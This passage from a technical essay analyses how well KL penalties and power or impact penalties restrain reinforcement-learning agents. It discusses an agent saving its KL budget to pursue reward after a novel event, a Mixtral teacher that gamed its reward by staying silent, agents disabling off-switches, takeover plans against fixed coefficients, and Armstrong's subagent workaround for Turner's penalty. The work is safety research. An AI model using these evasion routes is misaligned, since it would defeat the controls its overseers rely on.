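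Nobody can directly compute how often an agent visits each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell states visited by the trained policy from those visited by the reference policy. They used its output to estimate the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies. This requires running both policies throughout training, which could be expensive or dangerous outside a simulation.

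The estimates can also become extremely large. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the penalty on each step and discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating chi-squared divergence. Training crashed without the cap. But chi-squared divergence is supposed to be stricter than KL when ratios are very large, so these fixes weaken the protection against rare exploits. Raising or lowering the cap tenfold made little difference in these environments, which contain no exploit as extreme as those in the heavy-tail argument.

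Practical problems like these may help explain why the KL penalty has lasted. Lambert writes that researchers have published many other regularization methods and then dropped them when they built their next model.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

Chi-squared divergence still measures distance from a reference policy that designers assume is safe. Cohen and colleagues question that assumption. Before reinforcement learning, a language model has mostly learned to predict what people write, so it imitates the behavior of people whom designers trust. Designers want the agent to stay close to those people's behavior, but they can only penalize its distance from the imitation.

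An agent can be close to an imitation of people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The people's KL divergence from the imitation is 0.01 nats, so the imitation is very good by the standard used to train it. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

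An agent that pursues reward can also make such an action far more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove how small the KL penalty for this can be when the agent is penalized for departing from an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the people's behavior. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data.

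For every program that predicts the people well, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then pursues reward. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. When it does happen, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent that adopts this behavior is therefore at most Δ · log 2 nats from the imitator. (The paper's printed bound divides by log 2, which makes it about twice as loose as the proof allows.)

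The extra bits describe the event, the reward function, a procedure that searches for a good policy, and how close to optimal that policy should be. Their number doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or on how long the agent keeps pursuing reward afterwards. If Δ were 20, the agent could switch permanently to pursuing reward with a KL divergence of about 14 nats.

More training data hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened. The agent can imitate people until something new occurs and save its KL budget for that moment. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The event could be the clock reaching a certain time, and even a very distant time can have a short description, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The safe KL budget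 therefore grows far more slowly than the logarithm of the amount of data.

The theorem doesn't establish how large a safe budget is. A program that plans well in the real world might need 10,000 bits. The bound would then be about 6,900 nats, and a budget of 20 nats could be quite safe. But designers who set a budget per token could still allow a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent would accumulate 6,900 nats over 690,000 tokens.

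Replacing KL with another measure doesn't remove the problem. Chi-squared divergence would penalize the switch more heavily, with χ² as high as a million for Δ = 20, but the divergence is still finite for behavior the people would never show. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is worse than KL, because a cap on it lets an agent shift some probability to the highest-reward actions even if the reference policy never takes them.

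### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in a real language model. They had Mixtral, an open model, play both teacher and student in a 256-token conversation. They trained the teacher with PPO, rewarding it when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive.

They first tried a fixed KL coefficient β but had trouble finding one that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. A β large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy itself, which capped the KL at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

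With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

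GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, the average divergence per token halved, but empty replies became more common for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as common for the others. They therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence.

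Cohen and colleagues estimate that real teachers would behave this way in fewer than one conversation in 22,000 (about exp(10)). If so, the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from the people whom Mixtral imitates. The estimate is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which may well contain badly formatted transcripts with empty turns. The experiment does show that a simple, repetitive behavior can incur only a small KL penalty against a language model. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

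### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 5%, the imitator uses 0%. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

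As long as the correct model is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people. Capping its divergence from the imitator also caps its divergence from the people, and any finite cap prevents the agent from doing anything the people would never do.

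The main drawback is that the agent may have to ask for help often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had earlier proved that if you cube the imitator's chance of asking for help at each step, the sum of the cubes is finite, so requests become rarer. The chance could still be 1/√t at step t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend substituting a small collection of models when a mistake could be catastrophic.

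The imitator also has a setting, α, which determines how unlikely a model must be before the imitator discards it. To be 99% sure of never discarding the correct model, designers must set α below 1% of the weight that model had before any data came in. If that weight was one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million. Designers don't know the weight, and the lower they set α, the more often the agent will stop and ask for help.

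## Does a fixed penalty hold when the task reward grows?

A fixed coefficient gets weaker as the reward it has to outweigh grows. If every reward grows by the same factor, designers can restore the original behavior by multiplying β or λ by that factor. But if the rewards for gaining power grow faster than the rewards for ordinary work, there may be no coefficient at which the agent does the ordinary work safely.

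### A larger reward against the same penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that if the task reward grows by a factor of k, multiplying the power-penalty coefficient λ by k leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent whose reward is measured in cents instead of dollars therefore needs a λ 100 times as large to keep the same best policy.

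Rewards rarely grow this evenly. As an agent becomes more capable or gets access to more resources, it may find new plans that earn far more than its old ones. Suppose an agent has a modest plan with a reward of 1 and a power cost of 1, and a takeover plan with a reward of u and a power cost of 10. After the penalty, the modest plan is worth 1 − λ and the takeover is worth u − 10λ. The takeover is better when

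λ < (u − 1) / 9.

So λ = 1 rules out the takeover only until u reaches 10. Designers could raise λ, but the modest plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1.

| Reward for takeover (u) | Agent takes over | Agent does the modest job | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | λ below 0.11 | λ from 0.11 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 5 | λ below 0.44 | λ from 0.44 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 9 | λ below 0.89 | λ from 0.89 to 1 | λ above 1 |
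| 10 | λ below 1 | never | λ above 1 |
| 100 | λ below 10 | never | λ above 10 |

The range of useful λ values shrinks as u grows and disappears at u = 10. In general, no λ selects the modest plan unless it earns more reward per unit of power than the takeover, and changing λ doesn't affect these ratios.

The KL coefficient has a similar problem. In the earlier two-answer example, the flawed answer reached half of the output at β ≈ 0.44. If the reward model overrated that answer by 20 points instead of 2, the answer would reach half at β ≈ 4.4. A developer could use a β above 4.4, but the model would then learn very little from ordinary differences in quality. Even at β = 4.4, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another that scores one point lower by only about 1.26.

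### A task the agent can nearly finish

One response is to limit how much reward the task can provide. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an agent that maximizes its task utility minus a coefficient times its impact. They want the task utility to have a maximum that the agent can nearly reach fairly easily, and the penalty to have no maximum. The task reward can then never be large enough to justify an arbitrarily large impact.

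λ is easier to set when the agent can get close to the maximum utility by modest means. Suppose utility can't exceed 1, and the modest plan achieves 0.95 with a power score of 1. A takeover with a power score of 10 can add at most 0.05, so any λ above 0.05/9, or about 0.006, rules it out. The agent remains useful until λ reaches 0.95, so the range that works spans a factor of more than 100. If the modest plan achieved only 0.3, λ would have to be between about 0.08 and 0.3. If it achieved less than 0.1, no λ would both rule out a takeover that achieved 1 and keep the agent useful.

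The limit also has to apply to the total reward. An agent that can earn at most 1 point per step can still earn 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, and it may gain power to make sure it keeps earning them.

An unlimited penalty is hard to arrange. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with the AI on to one in which it was never switched on. In one version of their penalty, designers choose billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how much its being on changes the probability of each combination of values, and the penalty is the largest of these changes.

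A probability can't change by more than 1, so this penalty has a maximum. At λ = 0.5, an agent would accept the maximum penalty to raise its utility from 0.3 to 1. There are also so many combinations that each one is extremely improbable, so an AI could transform the world without changing any single probability by much, as long as it left the details unpredictable. Another of their measures is the largest change in the expected value of any utility function in a large set. That penalty has no maximum only if some of the functions have none.

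Armstrong and Levinstein worry instead that there may be no λ that is both safe and useful. Even a small success might have a large impact, because news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research. The agent would then either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the value of λ.

One proposed solution is to exempt the effects that designers want from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random recommendation would be the best performer one time in 1,000. The penalty can compare worlds with and without the AI, using only worlds where the recommended stock turned out best. The successful recommendation then doesn't count as impact, but taking over a stock exchange still does.

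In the two-plan example, an exemption like this would reduce the penalty on the modest plan. If that penalty, before multiplying by λ, fell from 1 to 0.01, there would be a λ at which the AI chose the modest plan until the takeover's reward reached 1,000, instead of 10. The exemption also carries a risk, because the AI's recommendation would no longer be penalized and could be dangerous.

### How the required λ grows with the reward limit

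In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) works out how large the safety weights must be for a given limit on the task reward. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility preservation, with a penalty between 0 and 1. The task reward lies between −B and B.

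Dividing the weight on low impact by the weight on the task gives λ. The theorem requires

λ > 2B / c,

where c is the smallest penalty that the designers want to be sure of deterring. The agent can gain at most 2B of task reward by switching from one action to another, so the inequality makes even the mildest such impact too expensive. If c is 0.1, λ must be above 20 when B is 1 and above 200 when B is 10.

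This is much stricter than a trade-off between reward and power, because the theorem guarantees an agent whose actions have no measured impact. In the two-plan example, a λ chosen this way would rule out the modest plan too.

When the agent learns its objectives imperfectly, a growing reward weakens the safety guarantee even before it violates the inequality. Nayebi shows that the probability of unsafe behavior is at most the total error multiplied by a sum of terms, one of which is 1/(c · w − 2B · v), where w is the weight on low impact and v is the weight on the task. Suppose c · w is 1, v is 0.1 and the total error is 0.01. This term then adds 1.25 percentage points to the upper bound on that probability at B = 1 and 50 points at B = 4.9, where the inequality still holds.

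The guarantee is weaker for agents that plan ahead. Let γ be the discount factor, which is how much the agent values reward one step later relative to reward now. For an agent that acts over many steps, the theorem requires

c · w − 2B · v > 2W · γ / (1 − γ),

where W is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. The left side is less than w, because c is at most 1. Low impact has the smallest of the four safety weights, so W is greater than 4w. The inequality can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9.

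An agent with such a low γ gives little weight to anything beyond its next action. The attainable utility gridworlds used a default γ of 0.996. Nayebi suggests that future systems could increase the gaps between the weights automatically as γ approaches 1, but wider gaps can't satisfy this inequality, because the safety weights appear on both sides. A different proof might give a better condition, but the current theorem doesn't cover the long-term planning that makes power useful.

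### Rescaling the reward

Designers could instead divide the reward by some measure of its size, as Ziegler and colleagues did, so that counting it in cents rather than dollars makes no difference.

Rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing λ, so it can't create a suitable coefficient where there was none, but it does change what the agent does at a fixed λ. In the two-plan example with u = 100, dividing by the largest reward gives the modest plan a reward of 0.01 and the takeover a reward of 1. At λ = 1, the agent then does nothing, whereas without rescaling it would take over. Doing nothing is a safer failure, but designers who see an idle agent may lower λ, and the agent takes over at any λ below 0.1.

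This method also requires designers to know the largest reward in advance. If they estimate the scale from a sample, the estimate depends on whether the sample includes the rare plans that matter most. Suppose that among 10,000 plans, about half earn 0, half earn 1, and one earns 1,000. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 10 with that plan and 0.5 without it. Missing that plan therefore makes the penalty about 20 times weaker relative to the reward, and the agent may still find the plan later.

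A rescaled reward also doesn't show why the original reward grew, and the right response depends on the cause. If someone changed the units, the designers should restore the old balance between reward and penalty. If the task became more valuable, they may want to allow somewhat more power in return. If the agent found a mistake in the reward, they have a reason to allow less power.

### A limit on power itself

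A cap on power isn't weighed against reward. With a limit of 5 units of power, the agent chooses the modest plan whether the takeover earns 10 or 10 million. Donald Hobson preferred a constraint for this reason. He imagined a plan with huge impact and far larger utility, and λ would have to be at least 10⁹⁵⁰ to make inaction better than that plan. Cohen and colleagues also turned to a KL budget after struggling to find a fixed β that worked.

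To set a cap, designers still need to know roughly how much power is dangerous. In the example, a cap of 12 would permit the takeover. A cap also gives the agent no reason to use less power than the cap allows. If there were a plan with a reward of 1.001 and a power cost of 4.9, the agent would prefer it to the modest plan, despite gaining almost nothing from the extra power. A penalty with λ = 0.5 would make the agent reject that plan. Designers could use both a penalty to discourage unnecessary use of power and a cap to rule out extreme use.

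The period the cap covers also matters. If it applied to each step, an agent could gain 10 units of power by gaining 1 unit ten times. If it applied to the agent's lifetime, five modest jobs that took 1 unit each would use up a limit of 5, and the agent would have to stop working. A penalty doesn't have this problem, because each job's reward only has to exceed the penalty for the power gained in that job.

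### Rescaling the penalty

Designers can also change the units of the power penalty. Attainable utility needs some rescaling because its size depends on the scale they happened to choose for the auxiliary rewards. If they multiply those rewards by 10, every change in attainable utility becomes 10 times as large.

Turner and colleagues suggest two ways to correct for this. Designers can divide the penalty by the penalty for some mild action, so that λ is the penalty for one mild action's worth of change. Or, if the auxiliary rewards are positive, they can divide it by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, as in the gridworld experiments.

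Dividing by the total makes the penalty depend on constants added to the auxiliary reward, which shouldn't matter. Suppose the agent could obtain 125 points for an auxiliary goal after doing nothing, and some action would reduce this by 12.5. The scaled penalty is 0.1λ. Now add 1 to the auxiliary reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.996, the 125 points become 375, but the action still reduces them by 12.5, so the penalty falls to 0.033λ even though the agent's abilities haven't changed. Dividing by the penalty for a mild action avoids this, because that penalty is a difference between two values and the added constant cancels out.

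Turner later revised the formula because an agent much more capable than the ones in the gridworlds could get around the original penalty. If the only auxiliary goal were to stay switched on, for example, the agent could build a machine that watches it and interferes whenever the agent pursues that goal. The agent's measured ability to stay on would remain the same while it gained any amount of power for its real task.

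Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary goal with the agent's own task. If Q(s, a) is the attainable utility for the task after action a, the penalty becomes

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅).

The agent can't become better able to do its task without a change in its ability to do its task, so the trick with the machine no longer works. But Q(s, a) includes the reward the agent earns immediately, so this formula penalizes the agent for doing its job. To fix that, write V(a) for the attainable utility the agent expects to have in the state it reaches after action a, and V(∅) for the same quantity after doing nothing. The penalty is now

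λ · |V(a) − V(∅)| / Q(s, ∅).

The agent can now collect any amount of reward in a single step without a penalty, as long as its future prospects stay the same. This is safe only if an agent that cares solely about its next reward is safe. Even a very large reward that the agent could get by one destructive action would add nothing to the penalty.

### Dividing by what the agent loses by waiting

The remaining problem is that the penalty is divided by Q(s, ∅), which is what the agent can still achieve if it does nothing for one step. Q(s, ∅) grows as the agent becomes more capable, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks.

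In Turner's example, attainable utility ranges from 0 to 1. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably requires taking power away from people. If there is no immediate reward and discounting is negligible, the formula gives a penalty of 0.8λ for the harmless gain and only 0.1λ for the dangerous one.

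To correct this, Turner divides by the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much attainable utility the agent loses by waiting one step:

λ · |V(a) − V(∅)| / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) ).

Here V(s) is the agent's attainable utility in its present state. Suppose a is the best action for the task and neither a nor waiting earns an immediate reward. Then V(s) is γ · V(a) and Q(s, ∅) is γ · V(∅), so the penalty is λ/γ, or about λ. The penalty is now about the same for raising attainable utility from 0.9 to 0.99 as for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, so it doesn't vanish when a capable agent can change its attainable utility only slightly.

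Turner's last revision was to penalize only increases:

λ · max( V(a) − V(∅), 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) ).

An agent that uses up a one-time opportunity, or deliberately settles for a less effective plan, reduces its own attainable utility, and there is no need to discourage that. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

The revised penalty deals with growing capability but not with a growing reward. If every task reward becomes 10 times as large, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the penalty stays the same, so λ still has to grow with the reward. Without the denominator, the penalty would grow with the reward and the same λ would continue to work. But the penalty would no longer protect against a more capable agent, because the penalty for going from 0.9 to 0.99 would be 0.09λ, less than a quarter of the 0.4λ for the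 harmless gain.

The revised penalty is also generally at most about λ per step. If an action earns at least as much immediate reward as waiting, the agent loses at least γ · (V(a) − V(∅)) by waiting, so the penalty can't exceed λ/γ. With γ = 0.996, the total discounted penalty over unlimited such steps is at most about 251λ. A takeover in ten steps incurs a penalty of about 10λ, however much power it brings, so at λ = 1 it is worthwhile once its reward is much above 10. If the task reward has no limit, it can outgrow this bounded penalty, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Levinstein recommended.

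The penalty can be larger when the agent gives up some reward now to gain power, but it then shrinks as the gain in power grows, when it should increase. Suppose the agent's best action gives up 1 point of reward now. If the action raises attainable utility by 1.1, the penalty is about 11.5λ. If it raises attainable utility by 100, the penalty is only about 1.01λ, because the agent would also lose more by waiting.

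Turner hoped to combine the revised penalty with the buffer theorem. This would require catastrophic plans to have perhaps ten times the penalty of reasonable ones, which may be possible if reasonable plans incur only mild penalties. But the theorem also needs an upper limit on utility, which the revised formula doesn't provide.

### Two thresholds for the same off-switch

Turner tried the revised penalty in the gridworld with the off-switch, where the agent can reach its goal only if it first disables the switch. The agent disables the switch for any λ up to 1 under the original one-step formula, but only for λ up to 0.125 under the revised one. A designer who took λ = 0.5 from an experiment with the revised formula and used that value with the original one would get an agent that disables its off-switch.

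The thresholds differ because the formulas penalize different things. With the original formula, nearly all of the penalty comes from reaching the goal, which brings a penalty of λ and a reward of 1. The revised formula puts no penalty on reaching the goal, but penalizes the steps that bring the agent closer to it. A threshold of 0.125 would fit a route with about eight such steps, since eight penalties of 0.125 add up to the goal's reward of 1.

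Both thresholds also depend on that reward. The scale equivalence gives the values for other rewards.

| Reward for reaching the goal | Original formula: disables the switch up to | Revised formula: disables the switch up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.125 |
| 10 | λ = 10 | λ = 1.25 |
| 100 | λ = 100 | λ = 12.5 |

With the revised formula, λ = 0.5 protects the switch when the goal is worth 1 but not when it is worth 4. A value of λ therefore means little unless designers also state how they scaled the penalty and how large the task reward is.

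With the lower threshold, the agent leaves the switch alone over a wider range of λ. But this gridworld can't show whether the agent would be useful at a safe λ, because the best outcome there is for the agent to accept being switched off and never reach the goal.

There is reason to doubt that it would. When an agent only has to walk down an empty corridor to collect a reward, each step brings the reward one step closer, while waiting delays it by one step. The revised penalty for each step is therefore λ/γ, the same as for an action that brings the agent one step closer to taking over. The agent would complete a harmless 20-step errand with a reward of 1 only if λ were below about 0.05, and at that value it would disable its off-switch in the gridworld.

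Other researchers raised a similar objection when Turner proposed the formula. They suspected that the agent would either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ. They suggested a test in which an agent can do nothing, put a strawberry on a plate, or do that and also take over the world. A good penalty should make the agent choose the strawberry alone at some λ, instead of switching directly from doing nothing to taking over as λ changes. Turner accepted that the formulas worked less well than he had hoped, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

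Armstrong described a way around the revised penalty that works at any λ. The agent builds a second AI that pursues the task and restricts the first agent, so that acting and doing nothing lead to the same result. V(a) then equals V(∅), so λ multiplies zero. The agent can also avoid a penalty during construction by programming the second AI so that delays don't matter. If the agent finishes on time, the second AI spends one step restraining it before starting on the task. If the agent finishes one step late, the second AI starts immediately. Continuing to build and pausing for a step therefore leave the same attainable utility.

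## How far results about KL penalties apply to power penalties

Some lessons about the KL coefficient β depend on how KL divergence treats rare behavior, so they don't apply to the power-penalty coefficient λ. Others, such as the need to raise the coefficient when every reward grows, apply to any penalty. A power penalty also has its own problems, because power is much harder to measure than KL divergence.

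### Rare acts and powerful acts

If training raises the probability of a rare act from p₀ to ε, it adds about ε · log(ε/p₀) nats of KL divergence, regardless of what the act does. If the act brings P units of power, a penalty on expected power adds λ · ε · P, regardless of how rare the act was before training. This comparison is deduced from the two formulas and is not a published result. The table gives invented examples.

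| Act | Probability before and after training | KL divergence (nats) | Power from the act | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a nonsense word | One in a billion, then 1% | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Seize a data center | One in a billion, then 1% | 0.15 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Accept administrator access | 0.5%, then 1% | 0.002 | 50 | 0.5 |

The KL penalty is the same for producing the nonsense word as for seizing the data center. It is almost zero for accepting administrator access, because the reference policy already did that fairly often. Seizing the data center every time would add about 21 nats, but seizing it 1% of the time would add very little.

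If the data center is worth 100 points of reward, seizing it 1% of the time gains 1 point on average. That gain outweighs the KL penalty, which is 0.15 at β = 1, but not the power penalty, which is 10 at λ = 1. If the data center were worth 2,000 points, the gain would be 20 points, which outweighs either penalty. Under the power penalty, an act beats doing nothing whenever its reward exceeds λ times the power it brings, however rare the act is.

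The best policy also changes gradually under a KL penalty as the reward grows, but abruptly under a power penalty. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the best policy seizes the data center 0.3% of the time if the reward is 15 and 99% of the time if it is 25. With a power penalty at λ = 1, it never does so if the reward is below 1,000 and always does so if the reward is above 1,000. A power penalty can therefore rule an act out, but designers won't see the act become more frequent as the reward approaches the threshold.

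The heavy-tail argument against KL penalties used an act that has a reward of t and is performed with probability 10/t, so it gains about 10 points on average. The next table shows how each penalty changes as t grows.

| Measure | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, if the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Expected power, if power equals reward | 10 | 10 |
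| Expected power, if power is the square root of reward | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Expected power, if power can't exceed 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

If power grows in proportion to reward, a λ above 1 makes the penalty on the act larger than its reward at any t. If power grows more slowly, any fixed λ eventually fails, just as any fixed β does when the tail is heavy. Nayebi's penalty has a maximum, and Turner's revised penalty generally does too, so both belong in the last row.

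### What the other lessons depend on

Measurements of reward models' tails are little help in choosing λ, the weight on the power penalty. They show how rare high scores are under the reference policy, but λ has to exceed the largest ratio of mistaken reward to measured power among the acts that designers want to prevent. Nobody has measured that ratio for a real task reward.

Aouad and colleagues' rule that a KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons would apply to a power penalty only if there were a way to convert nats into power. There isn't one, because a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can bring 10 units of expected power, as in the data center example, or none, as in the nonsense word example.

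Gao and colleagues found that β only decides where a run stops, but they were studying a quantity that grew gradually during training, whereas power can jump. Disabling an off-switch may take a single action, and an agent could go from never doing it to always doing it while the rest of its behavior hardly changes. A team that planned to stop training when power reached a limit might see nothing unusual until the agent had passed it.

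Their fitted curve also suggested that setting β too high still gives much of the possible improvement. This depends on the reference policy already being useful. With a power penalty, setting λ too high can keep the agent from doing the task at all, as happened in SafeLife when the agents stopped moving.

One argument against KL penalties does not apply to power penalties. Cohen and colleagues think that, in many settings, a safety penalty should at least prevent near-maximal reward. They expect a KL constraint to struggle with this because an imitator in a new situation may give reward-seeking enough probability that the KL penalty for it is small. A power penalty doesn't depend on that probability, so the penalty for a takeover doesn't shrink just because the situation is new. But this helps only if the measure of power counts the takeover as a gain.

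### Measuring power

Developers have both the trained model and the reference policy, so they can compute the probability each assigns to any text. Their estimate of the KL divergence is noisy, but the model can't reduce the true divergence without behaving more like the reference policy. To measure power, however, they have to estimate what an agent could do in situations that mostly never occur.

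*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains groups of agents on a task reward plus λ times a term that penalizes power. One agent's power over another is the reward the second would lose if the first took the most harmful action available. To compute this, the researchers try the harmful action and then return to the original situation, which requires a simulator they can reset. They tested the penalty in small environments where this was possible.

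*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) works from records of what agents did. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, and the paper averages it over the states the agent visits. Such records could miss an ability that an agent has but never uses. The paper also proposes empowerment as a proxy for general capability, so a penalty on it might simply make an agent worse at its job. (The paper only measures empowerment and doesn't penalize it.)

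Empowerment also doesn't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent that can reliably choose among eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, whatever they are. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that takes sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, where the vase will break. This makes some outcomes impossible and others possible, so empowerment may not change, and a penalty on losing it would then miss the broken vase. By the same reasoning, an agent that gave up several trivial abilities for the same number of dangerous ones might not appear to gain power.

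No coefficient can correct a measure that gives a good plan and a bad plan the same score. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved again. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to that position is therefore the same for both, and the agent takes the shorter route, leaving the box stuck. Penalties based on attainable utility, or on how many states the agent can still reach, led the agent to take the longer route.

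Krakovna and colleagues also tested a gridworld with an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losing abilities, compared with what it could have done had it never acted. Penalizing both gains and losses didn't lead it to disable the switch, though they note that such penalties can also discourage improvements that people want. For each penalty, they tried eight coefficients from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score of true performance, which the agent couldn't see and designers of a real agent would not have.

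*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that introduced attainable utility preservation, proposes measuring an agent's ability to achieve every computable goal so that the penalty has no gaps. It proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other, and concludes that an agent can't get around the penalty. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the other change must be. Practical versions of the penalty also measure only a small set of goals, which leaves room for the loophole that led Turner to revise it.

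The basic formula also compares the average attainable utility after acting with the average after waiting. Suppose an action has an even chance of raising attainable utility by 10 or lowering it by 10. The average change is zero, so there is no penalty, although the agent has a 50% chance of becoming much more powerful. At the next step, the formula compares acting with waiting from the agent's new state, so the earlier gain is never penalized.

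### A second agent that the penalty doesn't cover

An agent can get around Turner's revised penalty by building a second AI, as Armstrong describes, and the same method works against the original version. He gives an example in *Appendix*, a blog post about how such a subagent could become powerful. A robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one permanently gains the ability to teleport, which makes it very powerful in this world. The penalty is based on how soon the first robot could press a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

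The first robot starts two moves from a glowing square. With a large λ, it avoids getting closer or further away, so it zigzags down the corridor and presses the blue button without learning to teleport, which is what the designers want.

But the robot can do better by building a second robot from materials nearby. It stays two moves from a glowing square while it works, so its own attainable utility doesn't change. Once the second robot is finished, the first does nothing from then on, and its penalty is zero because its action is the same as inaction. The second robot goes to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The plan is worthwhile if building the second robot takes at least three fewer turns than walking.

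In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong considers ways to close the gap. The penalty could look several turns ahead and measure what the first agent could achieve if it followed some standard policy. But the first agent could get around this by programming the second to preserve that ability as long as the first follows the policy, and to do whatever it likes otherwise. The first agent would then depart from the policy immediately, which would free the second from the restriction.

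Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted works somewhat better. The second agent then can't do everything, because some of its actions would change what the first could achieve. But a ban meant to keep the agent from being able to do something now only keeps it from doing it. For example, the second agent can walk past a forbidden button if its program prevents it from pressing the button.

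Armstrong's general point holds even without a second agent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disabled its ability to turn while walking could also go straight past the forbidden button, because it could no longer press the button.

Turner had hoped that his revised penalty would prevent this. He asked why the agent would build a helper that kept the penalty at zero, since that helper would also have to stop the agent from getting better at its own task. Armstrong answered with the helper programmed so that delays don't matter. Turner largely accepted the general objection and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. In a comment on the teleporting example, he called this the main open problem in measuring impact.

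He expected the problem to be fixable, because earlier objections had been. But no revision had fixed it yet, and he accepted this as some evidence that it was harder.

The KL penalty has a related weakness when a language model can run programs. If the model writes a short program that then acts on its own, the KL divergence covers only the model's text, not what the program does later.

### Best plans and trained behavior

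Most of the results about β come from trained models. But much of the argument about λ, including the buffer theorem, is about which plan is best according to a formula, and a trained agent may not follow that plan.

Turner later added a warning to the blog posts in which he developed the power penalty. He wrote that the posts treat a reward function as specifying the agent's goal, which he called a serious misconception about how AI works. He thinks the reward often acts more like a learning rate for each training example. In a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, for instance, an action whose reward is 2 points above average gets an update twice as large as one whose reward is 1 point above average. The updates change what the network tends to do, but the network may never represent the reward as something to pursue.

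The power penalty's weight, λ, can directly discourage only actions that the agent tries in training. Suppose the average score is zero and an action earns a reward of 1 and gains half a unit of power. At λ = 1 its score is 0.5 and training makes it more likely, while at λ = 3 its score is −0.5 and training makes it less likely. But if the agent never tries to seize a data center during training, no value of λ directly discourages it from doing so. Any protection has to come from what the agent learns when it is penalized for smaller gains in power. The KL penalty affects every piece of text the model writes in training, so developers can at least observe how changing its weight, β, affects ordinary behavior.

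The warning also weakens some of the reasons for alarm, because an agent that never learned to maximize its reward might ignore a catastrophic plan that ranks first under the formula. But Turner had already extended his theorems about power-seeking from perfect maximizers to many other ways of making decisions, so an agent can seek power without maximizing perfectly. He states in his thesis that it offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

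The formula describes behavior more directly when a program applies the penalty while the agent is running. The program lists candidate actions, computes each one's score minus its penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. Changing λ then changes the choice immediately, without relying on what the agent learned in training.

### A λ that changes during deployment

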